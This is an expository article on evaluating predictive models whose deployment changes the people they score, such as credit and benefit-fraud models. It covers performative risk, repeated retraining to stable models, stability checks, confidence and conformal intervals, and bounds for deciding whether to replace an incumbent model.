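# Evaluating predictive models whose deployment changes the people they score

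## How a score can change the people it scores

Offline evaluation means using existing data to estimate how well a predictive model will perform, without putting the model to use. In the standard example, consumer lending, a lender fits a model to some of its past loans to predict who will default, then checks the predictions against the rest. If the results look good, the lender starts using the model to score new applicants. The check is informative only to the extent that these applicants resemble the old ones. But a new model changes whom the lender lends to and at what price, and people respond to both, so deploying the model can itself make the new applicants differ from the old ones.

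### Testing on past loans

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s at large American retailers and finance companies. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how a builder makes a default model. The builder starts with a sample of past accounts. Each account has an outcome, usually whether the borrower defaulted, and features, which are facts recorded before the outcome was known, such as late payments or the share of a credit limit in use. An old rule of thumb is that the sample should include at least 1,500 defaults. A statistical procedure, typically logistic regression, then gives each feature a weight, and the finished model adds up eight to fifteen weighted features to produce a score. The builder holds back part of the sample to test the model.

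Any such test needs a measure of error. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty, or loss, based on how far it was from the outcome, and a model's risk is its average loss over a population. Under squared loss, for example, predicting a 20% chance of default gives a loss of 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the applicant repays and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if the applicant defaults.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 20% of the applicants given a 20% chance of default do default. A model can rank people well without being calibrated. If a lender halved every probability from a calibrated model, the applicants would stay in the same order, but every probability would be too low. Calibration matters to the many lenders that set interest rates by estimated risk.

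People usually interpret a held-back test by assuming that the test records and future applicants come from the same population. A random hold-out sample cannot test this assumption, because it shares its years, lending rules and customers with the data used for fitting. It mostly guards against a model that has memorised quirks of its sample. Banks can also use out-of-time tests, which check a model on records from a later period than the one it was fitted to. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions both kinds of test and adds that validation generally comes before a model's first use. An out-of-time test catches some changes in the population. But if the lender used the same old model throughout both periods, the later records are no better than the earlier ones as evidence of how people would respond to a new model.

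### What deployment changes

The incumbent is the model now in use, and the candidate is the model being considered to replace it. Switching from the incumbent to the candidate can break the assumption by changing the features, the outcomes, or the record of outcomes.

Applicants may change their features. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of bank customers who alter their payment patterns because a model uses them. In the old data, low credit-card balances might have gone with reliable repayment because cautious people kept them low. Once the candidate model rewards low balances, a less cautious applicant can pay a card down the week before applying and run it up again the week after, which improves the feature without reducing the risk. Some changes are real, and a person who pays off debt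 for good has probably become a safer borrower. In benefit-fraud detection, claimants who learn which answers trigger an investigation may fill in the form differently, whether or not they are honest.

The terms of a loan may change whether the borrower repays it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field, describes a bank that estimates an elevated risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so raises the risk further. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could deal with this by predicting default at a given interest rate, and they consider changes in features harder to fix. But if the incumbent always charged similar borrowers similar rates, the records hold little evidence about how those borrowers would have fared at another rate. Similarly, in benefits, an investigation or a stopped payment can change what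 a claimant reports next month, and therefore whether there is any fraud to find.

A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, though the refusal need not change whether they would have. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, points out that lenders both train and evaluate their models on applicants they previously accepted, who are only part of the population a model has to score. A new model therefore cannot be tested on applicants it would approve but the current model refused. Likewise, a benefits agency does not learn whether a claim was fraudulent if nobody investigates it.

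These effects can occur together, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes of feedback loops in general. For example, an applicant who tidies up a credit file may win approval that the incumbent would have denied, at an interest rate that then affects repayment. The lender's records would then include a kind of borrower they had never included before.

### Drift that would have happened anyway

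Populations also change for reasons unrelated to a model. For example, unemployment may rise, a competitor may start targeting the safest borrowers, or a new law may change who can claim a benefit. Machine-learning researchers call such changes concept drift, whatever their cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats drift caused by a deployed model as a special case, and notes that one system can have both this drift and drift from other causes.

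A change is ordinary drift if it would have happened even if the lender had kept the incumbent model; otherwise, it is an effect of the new one. But the lender sees only what happened under the model it used. If defaults rise from 5% to 7% in the year after a launch, and the economy also weakens that year, the totals alone do not show how much of the rise the new model caused.

The pattern of a change also doesn't establish whether the model caused it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) sorts drift by its causal origin and reports that different origins produce different patterns in simulated data streams. A change in how outcomes arise can lower accuracy while the distribution of features stays the same, so a lender that watched only the mix of incoming applicants would miss it. But both a recession and a rise in interest rates caused by the model can have this effect. The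 Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance includes checking whether a model still performs as expected given changes in products, clients or market conditions, among other things. Such monitoring can detect a change without identifying its cause.

The right response to a shift depends on its cause. Refitting the model to recent data is sensible if the economy has shifted slowly, but if the model caused the shift, the refitted model may cause another.

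### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction that influences its own outcome can make that outcome more or less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton named the first case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells of a sound bank in 1932 that fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. By contrast, Merton remarks, predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. A footnote describes the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Later writers call this self-negating or self-defeating. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which drivers then switch to and fill.

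The loan example differs slightly from Merton's prophecy, which starts out false and becomes true. A bank may correctly estimate a borrower's risk at 20% under the old terms, then raise the risk to 26% by charging more. People call this prediction self-fulfilling because the outcome moved in the direction of the warning, even though 20% is now too low. If the bank had instead responded to the same score with a smaller loan or a gentler repayment plan, the risk might have dropped to 12%, making the prediction self-defeating and too high. Whether the risk rises or falls therefore depends as much on what the lender does with the score as on the score itself.

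Neither direction is good or bad in itself, and accuracy after deployment is a poor guide to whether the model helped or harmed people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though they respond to it best. They die sooner than before, and the model separates long survivors from short ones more sharply than it did on the old records. Conversely, when a model directs help to people at high risk and the help works, the model's measured performance can fall.

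The same work also shows that if a model calibrated on historical data is deployed to guide treatment and is still calibrated afterwards, then for every type of patient either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. The predicted probability for each type of patient is fixed, so if it matches the outcome frequency both before and after deployment, that frequency has not changed. The result applies to a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. With many features, harm to some patients and benefit to others with the same score could cancel out, and the model could stay calibrated even if its deployment had large effects. Still, the result shows that stable calibration does not prove a model is useful.

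### The question in symbols

Let φ be the incumbent model and θ the candidate. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distribution map, D, which takes a model and returns the population that results from deploying it, meaning the joint distribution of features and outcomes. D(φ) is the population the lender has had so far, and D(θ) is the one it would get by switching to θ. In causal inference terms, D(θ) is the result of an intervention that sets the model to θ. "Deploying θ" has to include the cut-offs and interest rates that go with the scores, because the same scores with different interest rates would produce different repayment.

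Let Risk(θ, D) stand for the average loss of model θ on a population D. Two quantities then need to be kept apart:

- Offline risk, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the candidate's average loss on data produced under the incumbent. Perdomo and colleagues call it decoupled performative risk.
- Performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), is the candidate's average loss on the population that its own deployment produces.

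The lender can compute the offline risk and wants the performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect them with an identity:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A held-back test estimates the term before the bracket. The bracket is the effect of the change in population, which the lender can't measure directly before deployment because it has no data from D(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can therefore achieve low performative risk either by predicting well under present conditions, which they call learning, or by changing the population so that prediction is easier, which they call steering.

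The bracketed term is zero for the incumbent, because Risk(φ, D(φ)) is already PR(φ). So when a lender compares the incumbent with a new candidate in the usual way, by running both on the same held-back records, it is comparing the incumbent's performative risk with the candidate's offline risk, which are different quantities.

An invented example shows how far an offline test can mislead. In a group of applicants with identical features, 20% default under the incumbent. The incumbent predicts a 10% risk for them, and the candidate correctly predicts 20%. The incumbent's average squared loss is 0.170 and the candidate's is 0.160, so the candidate wins the offline test. We then deploy the candidate under each of the two responses described earlier.

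| Situation | Candidate's prediction | Actual default rate | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back records from the incumbent | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Deployed, with higher interest rates | 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| Deployed, with gentler repayment terms | 20% | 12% | 0.112 |

With higher interest rates, the model that did better in the offline test has a larger loss than the incumbent had. Its calibration error is larger with gentler terms, at eight percentage points instead of six, but its loss falls because the outcome has become rarer and is therefore easier to predict. The offline test gives a loss of 0.160 in both cases.

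D(φ) covers everyone who applies under the incumbent model, but the lender knows outcomes only for the applicants it approved. It can therefore compute the candidate model's loss on those applicants. To estimate the full offline risk, which also includes the applicants it refused, it needs further assumptions.

Perdomo and colleagues also simplify by requiring that the same model always produce the same population, whenever it is deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a distribution map stateless and consider its simplicity an advantage. For a navigation service, where traffic settles within hours, this may be accurate enough. Loan applicants can take far longer to work out how to score well under a new model, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, and in the meantime the population is neither D(φ) nor D(θ). Some later work therefore uses a map that depends on the previous population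 as well as on the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues also knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Experiments in this research area use invented populations, or real data with an invented response added.

The basic map leaves out ordinary drift as well. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put it back by letting the population at time t be a mixture:

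D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here P_t is a population that changes over time for outside reasons, and α_t, a number between 0 and 1, is its share of the mixture. At α_t = 0 the formula reduces to the original framework, and at α_t = 1 the model has no influence and all drift comes from outside causes. The formula treats the two sources of drift as separate, though in lending they may interact. Because D itself stays fixed, the formula cannot directly represent a recession that makes borrowers more vulnerable to the same rise in their interest rate.

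## Retraining until a model fits the data it produces

If people respond to predictions, a forecaster can't simply correct for the response, because people may respond to the corrected prediction too. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this problem in a 1928 thesis, when many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he argued that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome, so economic theory and statistics alone cannot make forecasting possible.

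### A forecast that comes true after publication

In reply, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. In a separate paper, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may attract voters to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). All three argued that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that comes true after publication, if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction.

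Let P be the published forecast of some share between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(P) be the share that results from publishing it. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one such forecast exists. Because every share is between 0 and 1, R(P) − P is at least 0 when P = 0 and at most 0 when P = 1, so it must equal 0 for some P from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to several forecasts at once.

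Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers that share by a quarter of a point. If a forecaster published 60%, the candidate would win only 57.5%. A forecast of 58% would be correct, because publishing it would lower the candidate's share by two points, from 60% to 58%.

The forecaster has to know R to work this out. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be about 58.9%. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that knowing R includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, and that a forecaster may never discover the correct forecast even though it exists. In more complex settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*,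 studied economies with uncertainty and found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Repeated risk minimization

A lender's model makes a separate prediction for each applicant, and these predictions can change features as well as outcomes. The lender does not know how the population will respond, but it can deploy a model, collect data, fit a new model to that data, deploy the new model, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call an idealised version of this procedure repeated risk minimization. Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest average loss on D(θ), the population that θ produces. The lender starts with some model θ₀, then deploys θ₁ = G(θ₀), θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on.

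The procedure is idealised because it assumes the lender has unlimited data, waits for the population to settle before refitting, and sees everyone's outcome, including what refused applicants would have done.

A model is performatively stable if θ = G(θ). Fitting a new model to the data it produces then returns the same model, so retraining stops. A stable model is the machine-learning counterpart of a forecast that comes true after publication, although it need not predict every individual correctly. It only has to do at least as well on the data it produces as any other model the lender could have chosen.

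Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model under conditions on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the population can move. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce are at most εd apart. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the share of people moved times how far their records move.
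- Smoothness, β, limits how strongly the data affect the fit. Fitting a model means moving its parameters downhill on the loss until the slope is zero. If a record changes by one unit, the slope of its loss changes by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have. For each unit that the parameters move, the slope changes by at least γ. A loss with high curvature has a sharp minimum, which a small disturbance cannot move far.

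If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

The proof bounds how far apart two models can be after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, the populations they produce are at most εd apart, so the slopes of the average loss on those populations differ by at most βεd at any given parameter value. Because each slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two minima are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, G is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, the stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

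If the factor is 0.5, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. If the factor is 0.9, the distance is only guaranteed to fall to 35% of its original size after ten rounds, which would take ten years for a lender that needs a year to observe defaults.

The condition is also hard to check. Data from a single deployed model contain no information about ε, because ε describes a difference between populations. A lender that has deployed several models can compare the populations that followed, but ordinary drift affects that comparison. Also, ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, including those the lender has never deployed.

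The curvature condition is strict because it applies to the loss on every record. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the two most common losses, squared loss and the log loss used in logistic regression, fail it unless the model's builder adds a penalty on large weights. With several features, many combinations of weights give a particular person the same prediction, so that person's loss is flat in some directions.

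### How retraining can fail

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example with no stable model. A model assigns a number θ between 0 and 1 to everyone in a group and incurs squared loss. If θ is at least ½, every outcome is 0, and if θ is below ½, every outcome is 1. A benefits agency, for instance, might investigate a type of claim whenever the predicted fraud rate reaches 50%. Every claimant would cheat if there were no investigations, and none would if there were. An agency that starts by predicting 0 sees only fraud, so it refits and predicts 1. It then sees no fraud and goes back to 0, and the cycle never ends. Each new model has zero loss on the data used to fit it and a loss of 1, the maximum, once deployed. The lowest performative risk is 0.25, at θ = ½, but retraining on the resulting data would replace that model too.

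The cause is the jump at ½, which also breaks the 1954 argument. Jumps matter in practice because organisations often act on cut-offs. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted probability falls below a cut-off receive extra help, and the likelihood of graduation jumps at that cut-off. But a jump for individuals need not produce a jump in the population. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, describe a lender that approves applicants above a cut-off score, where receiving the loan changes an applicant's repayment probability by λ. Moving the cut-off affects only the applicants whose decision flips. If the density of scores never exceeds B, moving the cut-off by d changes the population by at most λBd, so the population responds continuously. But when only a few scores are possible, a small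 change can flip the decision for many people at once.

Retraining can also fail without a jump. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ, and the loss is βyθ. The loss is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. If the lender deploys a positive θ, outcomes are slightly positive and the best-fitting model is −1. Outcomes then become slightly negative, the best fit becomes +1, and retraining alternates between the two extremes, however small ε is. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only by starting there.

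Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped, including ε < γ/β, though it does not necessarily fail above that threshold. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard just above the threshold, so the difficulty is not specific to retraining. Problems in PPAD, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, always have a solution, but researchers believe no efficient method solves all of them. The hard cases begin closer to the threshold as the required accuracy increases.

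### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models, which means it performs best when each model is tested on the population its own deployment would produce. A stable model is best only when every model is tested on the population produced by deploying the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction.

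The coin can stand for a loan. X is +1 for applicants with a recent missed payment and −1 for the rest. The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θX, and deploying it makes the true probability 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the difference the missed payment makes by itself and ε is how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction. Setting μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 gives unrealistically high default rates but keeps the arithmetic simple.

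The lender begins with θ = 0, predicting 50% for everyone, and observes default rates of 70% and 30% in the two groups. The best fit is therefore θ = 0.2. Deploying this model moves the rates to 74% and 26%, so the next fit is 0.24, followed by 0.248, and the sequence approaches 0.25. Each round cuts the remaining distance to a fifth of its previous size, which is exactly the factor in the theorem because β and γ are both 2 here. At θ = 0.25 the model predicts 75% and 25%, and those are the rates that occur.

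To find the optimal model, consider the average squared loss of a model θ on data produced by a model φ:

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 0.25 − 2(0.2 + 0.2φ)θ + θ²

Retraining treats φ as fixed and minimises over θ, which gives θ = 0.2 + 0.2φ. The performative risk sets φ equal to θ before minimising:

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²

This is lowest at θ = 1/3. The losses of the two models on each other's data are as follows.

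| Source of the data | Loss of the stable model (θ = 0.25) | Loss of the optimal model (θ = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable model deployed | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Optimal model deployed | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

A lender using the stable model would test the optimal model on its existing records, find a loss of 0.1944 compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, and reject it. But deploying the optimal model would reduce the loss to 0.1833. The offline evaluation ranks the two models in the wrong order, even with unlimited data and no error in measuring outcomes.

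Deploying the optimal model would not correct the ranking, because the stable model still looks better on the records the optimal model produces, with a loss of 0.1792. A lender that kept retraining would return to 0.25. It would see an apparent improvement when it switched, and then its actual loss would rise. The correct comparison is between the entries on the table's diagonal, and no single dataset can provide both.

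The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model because of how it changes borrowers' outcomes. It predicts default rates of 83.3% and 16.7%, but the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%, an error of 6.7 percentage points for each group. Its extreme predictions push the groups' default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict, and this lowers the loss by more than the calibration error raises it. Borrowers with a missed payment default more often than under the stable model. The model is optimal only for the lender's loss function, and a lender that cared about the number of defaults in this group would need a different loss function.

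Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data, meaning the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. A weak response (small ε) makes the populations of different models similar, so performative risk stays close to ordinary risk, and high curvature (large γ) ensures that models with similar risk have similar parameters. In the coin example, with θ restricted to values from 0 to 1, L is 2, so the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is about 0.083. The bound can therefore be very loose, and offline evaluation can still rank nearby models wrongly.

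Searching for the optimal model directly is harder than retraining. Perdomo and colleagues show that performative risk can be concave, curving downwards like a hill, even when every condition for convergence holds. Methods that move downhill from a starting point may then end at the wrong edge of the range. A direct search also requires the lender to know how D changes with θ, whereas retraining requires only data from the model in use.

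### What a stability check certifies

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple test for stability. The lender collects data under its current model, fits the best model it can to those data, and checks whether the current model does at least as well. If it does, no other model in the class has a lower average loss on the present population, up to sampling error. If the population responds only to the model, the lender also has no reason to expect retraining again to change anything.

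A model that passes the check may still perform worse than another model would if deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces give no reason to change it, though a model with lower loss may exist. Even the optimal model can fail the check, as it does in the coin example, where the model that would replace it is worse once deployed. To estimate how an undeployed model would perform, the lender needs a further assumption about how far the population can move.

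The check would be useless for choosing a model in the extreme case where a group's default rate always equaled the rate the lender predicted. Predictions of 5% and 50% would both be stable and perfectly calibrated, although their average squared losses would be 0.0475 and 0.25. Here εβ/γ equals 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees a unique stable model, and repeated retraining would never move the lender from its initial prediction.

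### Stability without a single stable model

Farina and Perdomo show that, however applicants respond, a lender can achieve a form of stability by randomising over several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the combined data that the mixture produces.

Farina and Perdomo's method comes from online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a model, observes a loss, and updates the model in each round. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. In a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such an algorithm runs for T rounds, a mixture giving equal weight to its T models is stable to within the average regret. The proof relies on no-regret guarantees holding even if an opponent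 chooses the data after seeing the current model, so they also hold for a population that responds to the model. The average difference between the sampled losses and their expected values goes to zero as T grows.

Suppose that the agency in the fraud example that had no stable model now refits to all its past data instead of only the latest round, with one observation per round. Starting from 0, its predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. The combined data are about half zeros and half ones, and no single prediction does better on them than 1/2. The mixture is stable in the limit. It is also optimal here, though Farina and Perdomo note that stable mixtures are not always optimal.

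The result holds even when ε is large and the response is discontinuous. For convex losses, the remaining instability falls at least as fast as 1/√T, and for squared loss and log loss it falls roughly as fast as 1/T. The result also extends to populations that depend on the whole history of deployed models, and to several organisations deploying models at once. Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result, which concerns single models, by allowing mixtures.

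For a lender, the main drawback is the number of rounds, because each one involves deploying a model and waiting for outcomes. Randomising also means that two applicants with identical files may receive different scores. A stable mixture has the same limitation as a stable model, since its guarantee covers only how it compares with alternatives on the data the mixture produced.

### Confidence intervals for retrained models

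The convergence theorem assumes unlimited data. With finite samples, each fitted model has some error, and deploying it shifts the population that the next sample comes from. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived confidence regions for the parameters of models retrained this way. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in an expanded paper with the same title, developed the method further and tested it in simulations.

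For a model with one parameter, their formula for the variance in each round is

V₍ₜ₊₁₎ = g² Vₜ + Σₜ

where Σₜ is the usual sampling variance of the current round, Vₜ is the variance carried over from earlier rounds, and g is the rate at which the next fitted model changes with the deployed one. In the coin example g is 0.2, so past errors add only about 4% to the variance in the long run. At g = 0.57, they add almost 50%.

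Gao and colleagues simulated a lending market in which higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers. They first considered a lender that fits a model once and computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval. Over 10,000 repetitions, the interval contained the best model for the original population about 95% of the time but contained the stable model only 82% of the time. With much stronger feedback, coverage of the stable model fell to 4%. That simulation also used five times as many observations, which narrowed the interval without moving it closer to the stable model.

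Retraining removed most of this problem but not the error inherited from earlier rounds. After 20 rounds with strong feedback, intervals that left out the variance from earlier rounds contained the stable model 92% of the time. Including that variance raised the figure to nearly 97%, slightly above the target because Gao and colleagues widen the interval to allow for incomplete convergence.

The correction requires an estimate of g, which depends on how the population responds to the model. If the lender doesn't already know this response, it estimates it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model, changing one parameter at a time, and comparing the resulting data. A credit score with eight to fifteen weights needs at least eight to fifteen extra versions per round. The interval is for the stable model that retraining approaches, and it can be narrow and correct even if that model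 performs poorly compared with the optimal one.

### Conformal prediction at a stable point

Conformal prediction measures the uncertainty about an individual applicant, which confidence intervals for parameters do not. It gives each person a set of possible outcomes, chosen to contain the true outcome with a specified probability, such as 90%. For a loan, the set might be "repay", "default" or both. The usual method uses held-back data to decide how large the sets must be. It works for almost any model and distribution, but new applicants must come from the same population as the held-back data, and deployment can change that population.

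Mahrous and Di Pietro study how to obtain the guarantee on the population of a stable model. They measure sensitivity, s, by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations assign to any event. If the lender retrains to within a distance d of the stable model, deploys the result, and then calibrates the size of the sets on fresh data, coverage on the stable model's population is at most s × d below the target. The lender therefore doesn't have to reach the stable model exactly, but the calibration data must be collected after the final deployment.

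The amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − s)², which is four times as much at s = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at s = 0.9. The coin example shows why. Its stable model is μ/(1 − ε), so an error in estimating μ is multiplied by 1/(1 − ε). To offset this, the lender has to estimate μ more precisely by the same factor, and the sample size needed grows with the square of the precision.

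If s is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite sample can guarantee the coverage for every possible population while also giving informative sets. A particular population with high sensitivity may still be manageable, but a lender that knows only that s is at least 1 can't have this guarantee.

Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested the method on a public credit-scoring dataset, with simulated applicants who manipulate their features. As manipulation became stronger, the coverage of intervals calibrated on the historical data fell well below the 90% target. Retraining and recalibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals markedly wider.

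## How wrong past data can be about a new model

To choose between its incumbent model φ and a retrained, untried candidate θ, a lender needs to know how far the candidate's offline risk could be from its performative risk. The lender can't measure this difference, Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)), before deploying θ, but it may be able to bound it.

### Low loss without good outcomes

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which lowers a model's loss on past data (the offline risk), from steering, which changes the population so that the loss after deployment is lower than the offline risk. But a population that is easier to predict may not be better off. If a calibrated model gives everyone in a group the same default probability p, its average squared loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 whether 10% or 90% of the group default. If a lender pushed a group's default rate from 70% to 90%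 and predicted both rates correctly, the model's average squared loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

The loss function also omits the harm a default does to the borrower. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review work by Liu and colleagues (2018), who model this harm and show that standard fairness criteria, such as equal true positive rates across groups, may not help a disadvantaged group in the long run. They also cite Martin (2023) on "predatory predictions", where performativity and economic incentives together favour false positives.

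How much an organisation can gain by steering depends on its power over the people it scores. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure that power as performative power, the largest average change in people's data that the organisation could cause. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of the model that is best on current data exceeds the lowest possible by at most a constant times performative power. An organisation with no such power therefore has nothing to gain from steering. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most performative power, while competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. A benefits agency resembles the monopoly, because claimants can't take their claims elsewhere.

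### A bound on the effect of the shift

The bound uses the earth mover's distance between D(φ) and D(θ), also known as the Wasserstein distance and written W. If a record moves a distance m between the two populations, the candidate's loss on it changes by at most Lm, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement. The average loss therefore changes by at most L times the average distance moved, which is W. Sensitivity then limits W to ε times the distance between the two models' parameters, ‖θ − φ‖. Putting these together:

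|Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ L × W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ L × ε × ‖θ − φ‖

The first inequality follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem, which also implies that, for any two populations, some loss function with constant L reaches the bound. A lender that knows only L and W therefore can't get a smaller bound that holds for every such loss function.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a similar argument works when the loss is bounded and the shift is measured by total variation. The change in average loss is then at most the range of the loss times the share of people whose records change. In the invented loan example from the first section, the candidate predicts a 20% risk for everyone, so its loss is always 0.04 or 0.64, a range of 0.60. Higher interest rates make an extra 6% of borrowers default,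 so the bound is 0.60 × 0.06 = 0.036. The average loss rises by exactly that much, from 0.160 to 0.196, because every change raises the loss. If some changes raised it and others lowered it, the average loss would change by less than the bound.

### A decision rule

Let the candidate's offline gain be the incumbent's loss minus the candidate's loss, both measured on the incumbent's data. The incumbent's loss on these data is already its performative risk, so only the candidate's figure is uncertain. Its true gain from deployment lies within B = Lε‖θ − φ‖ of the offline gain. This gives a rule:

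- If the offline gain is greater than B, the candidate will beat the incumbent.
- If the candidate does worse offline by more than B, it will lose to the incumbent.
- Otherwise, the data and the bound do not settle which model is better.

Suppose L = 1, ε = 0.1 and the offline gain is 0.020. The answer depends on how far the candidate is from the incumbent.

| Distance between models | Bound B | Range of possible true gains | Conclusion |
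|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.035 | The candidate is better |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | −0.010 to 0.050 | Either could be better |

The rule would also have kept the lender from rejecting the optimal model in the coin example, because that model's offline deficit of 0.007 is smaller than its bound of 0.011.

The rule can never justify replacing a performatively stable model, because no candidate does better on that model's data. It can only justify rejecting a candidate or be inconclusive. A lender can use it to tell which of two undeployed candidates is better only if their offline risks differ by more than the sum of their bounds.

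These calculations assume that the lender has measured offline risk exactly and that only the model changes the population. If the population also drifts by a distance v between data collection and deployment, whichever model is in use, each model's risk can change by up to Lv. The lender then needs an offline gain of more than B + 2Lv to be sure that the candidate will do better than the incumbent would have over the same period. In the conclusive row of the table, the gain exceeds the bound by 0.005, so a drift of 0.0025 would make the result inconclusive.

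### Why the rule is hard to apply

The lender can usually work out L, because it chooses the loss function and the candidate model. It rarely knows ε, for the reasons given earlier. Comparing past deployments can show that an assumed value of ε is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough.

Jagadeesan and colleagues describe some factors that make ε large. For a traffic app, it grows with the number of users, and when people adapt strategically, it grows with how easily they can change their features. These factors help a lender judge which of two scoring systems is likely to be more sensitive, but they don't give a number for either. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) proposes defining sensitivity by differences in prediction error, which are easier to calculate than distances between populations. But the lender still needs data from a population to calculate the error on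 it.

A lender can instead use the rule in reverse and calculate how large ε would have to be to overturn the offline result. This break-even value, the offline gain divided by L‖θ − φ‖, is about 0.133 for the nearer candidate in the table and 0.067 for the farther one. The lender then has to judge whether the true sensitivity could be that high. That may still be difficult, but it concerns only one number, and people who disagree about the candidate can state the value they assume.

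Distance between parameters may also be a poor measure of how differently two models treat people. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, it has to multiply the income weight by 1,000 to keep every prediction the same. The parameters are then far apart although the two models behave identically. Swapping two internal units in a neural network, along with their connections, also changes the parameters without changing the predictions. Conversely, a small change in one weight can move many applicants across an approval cut-off.

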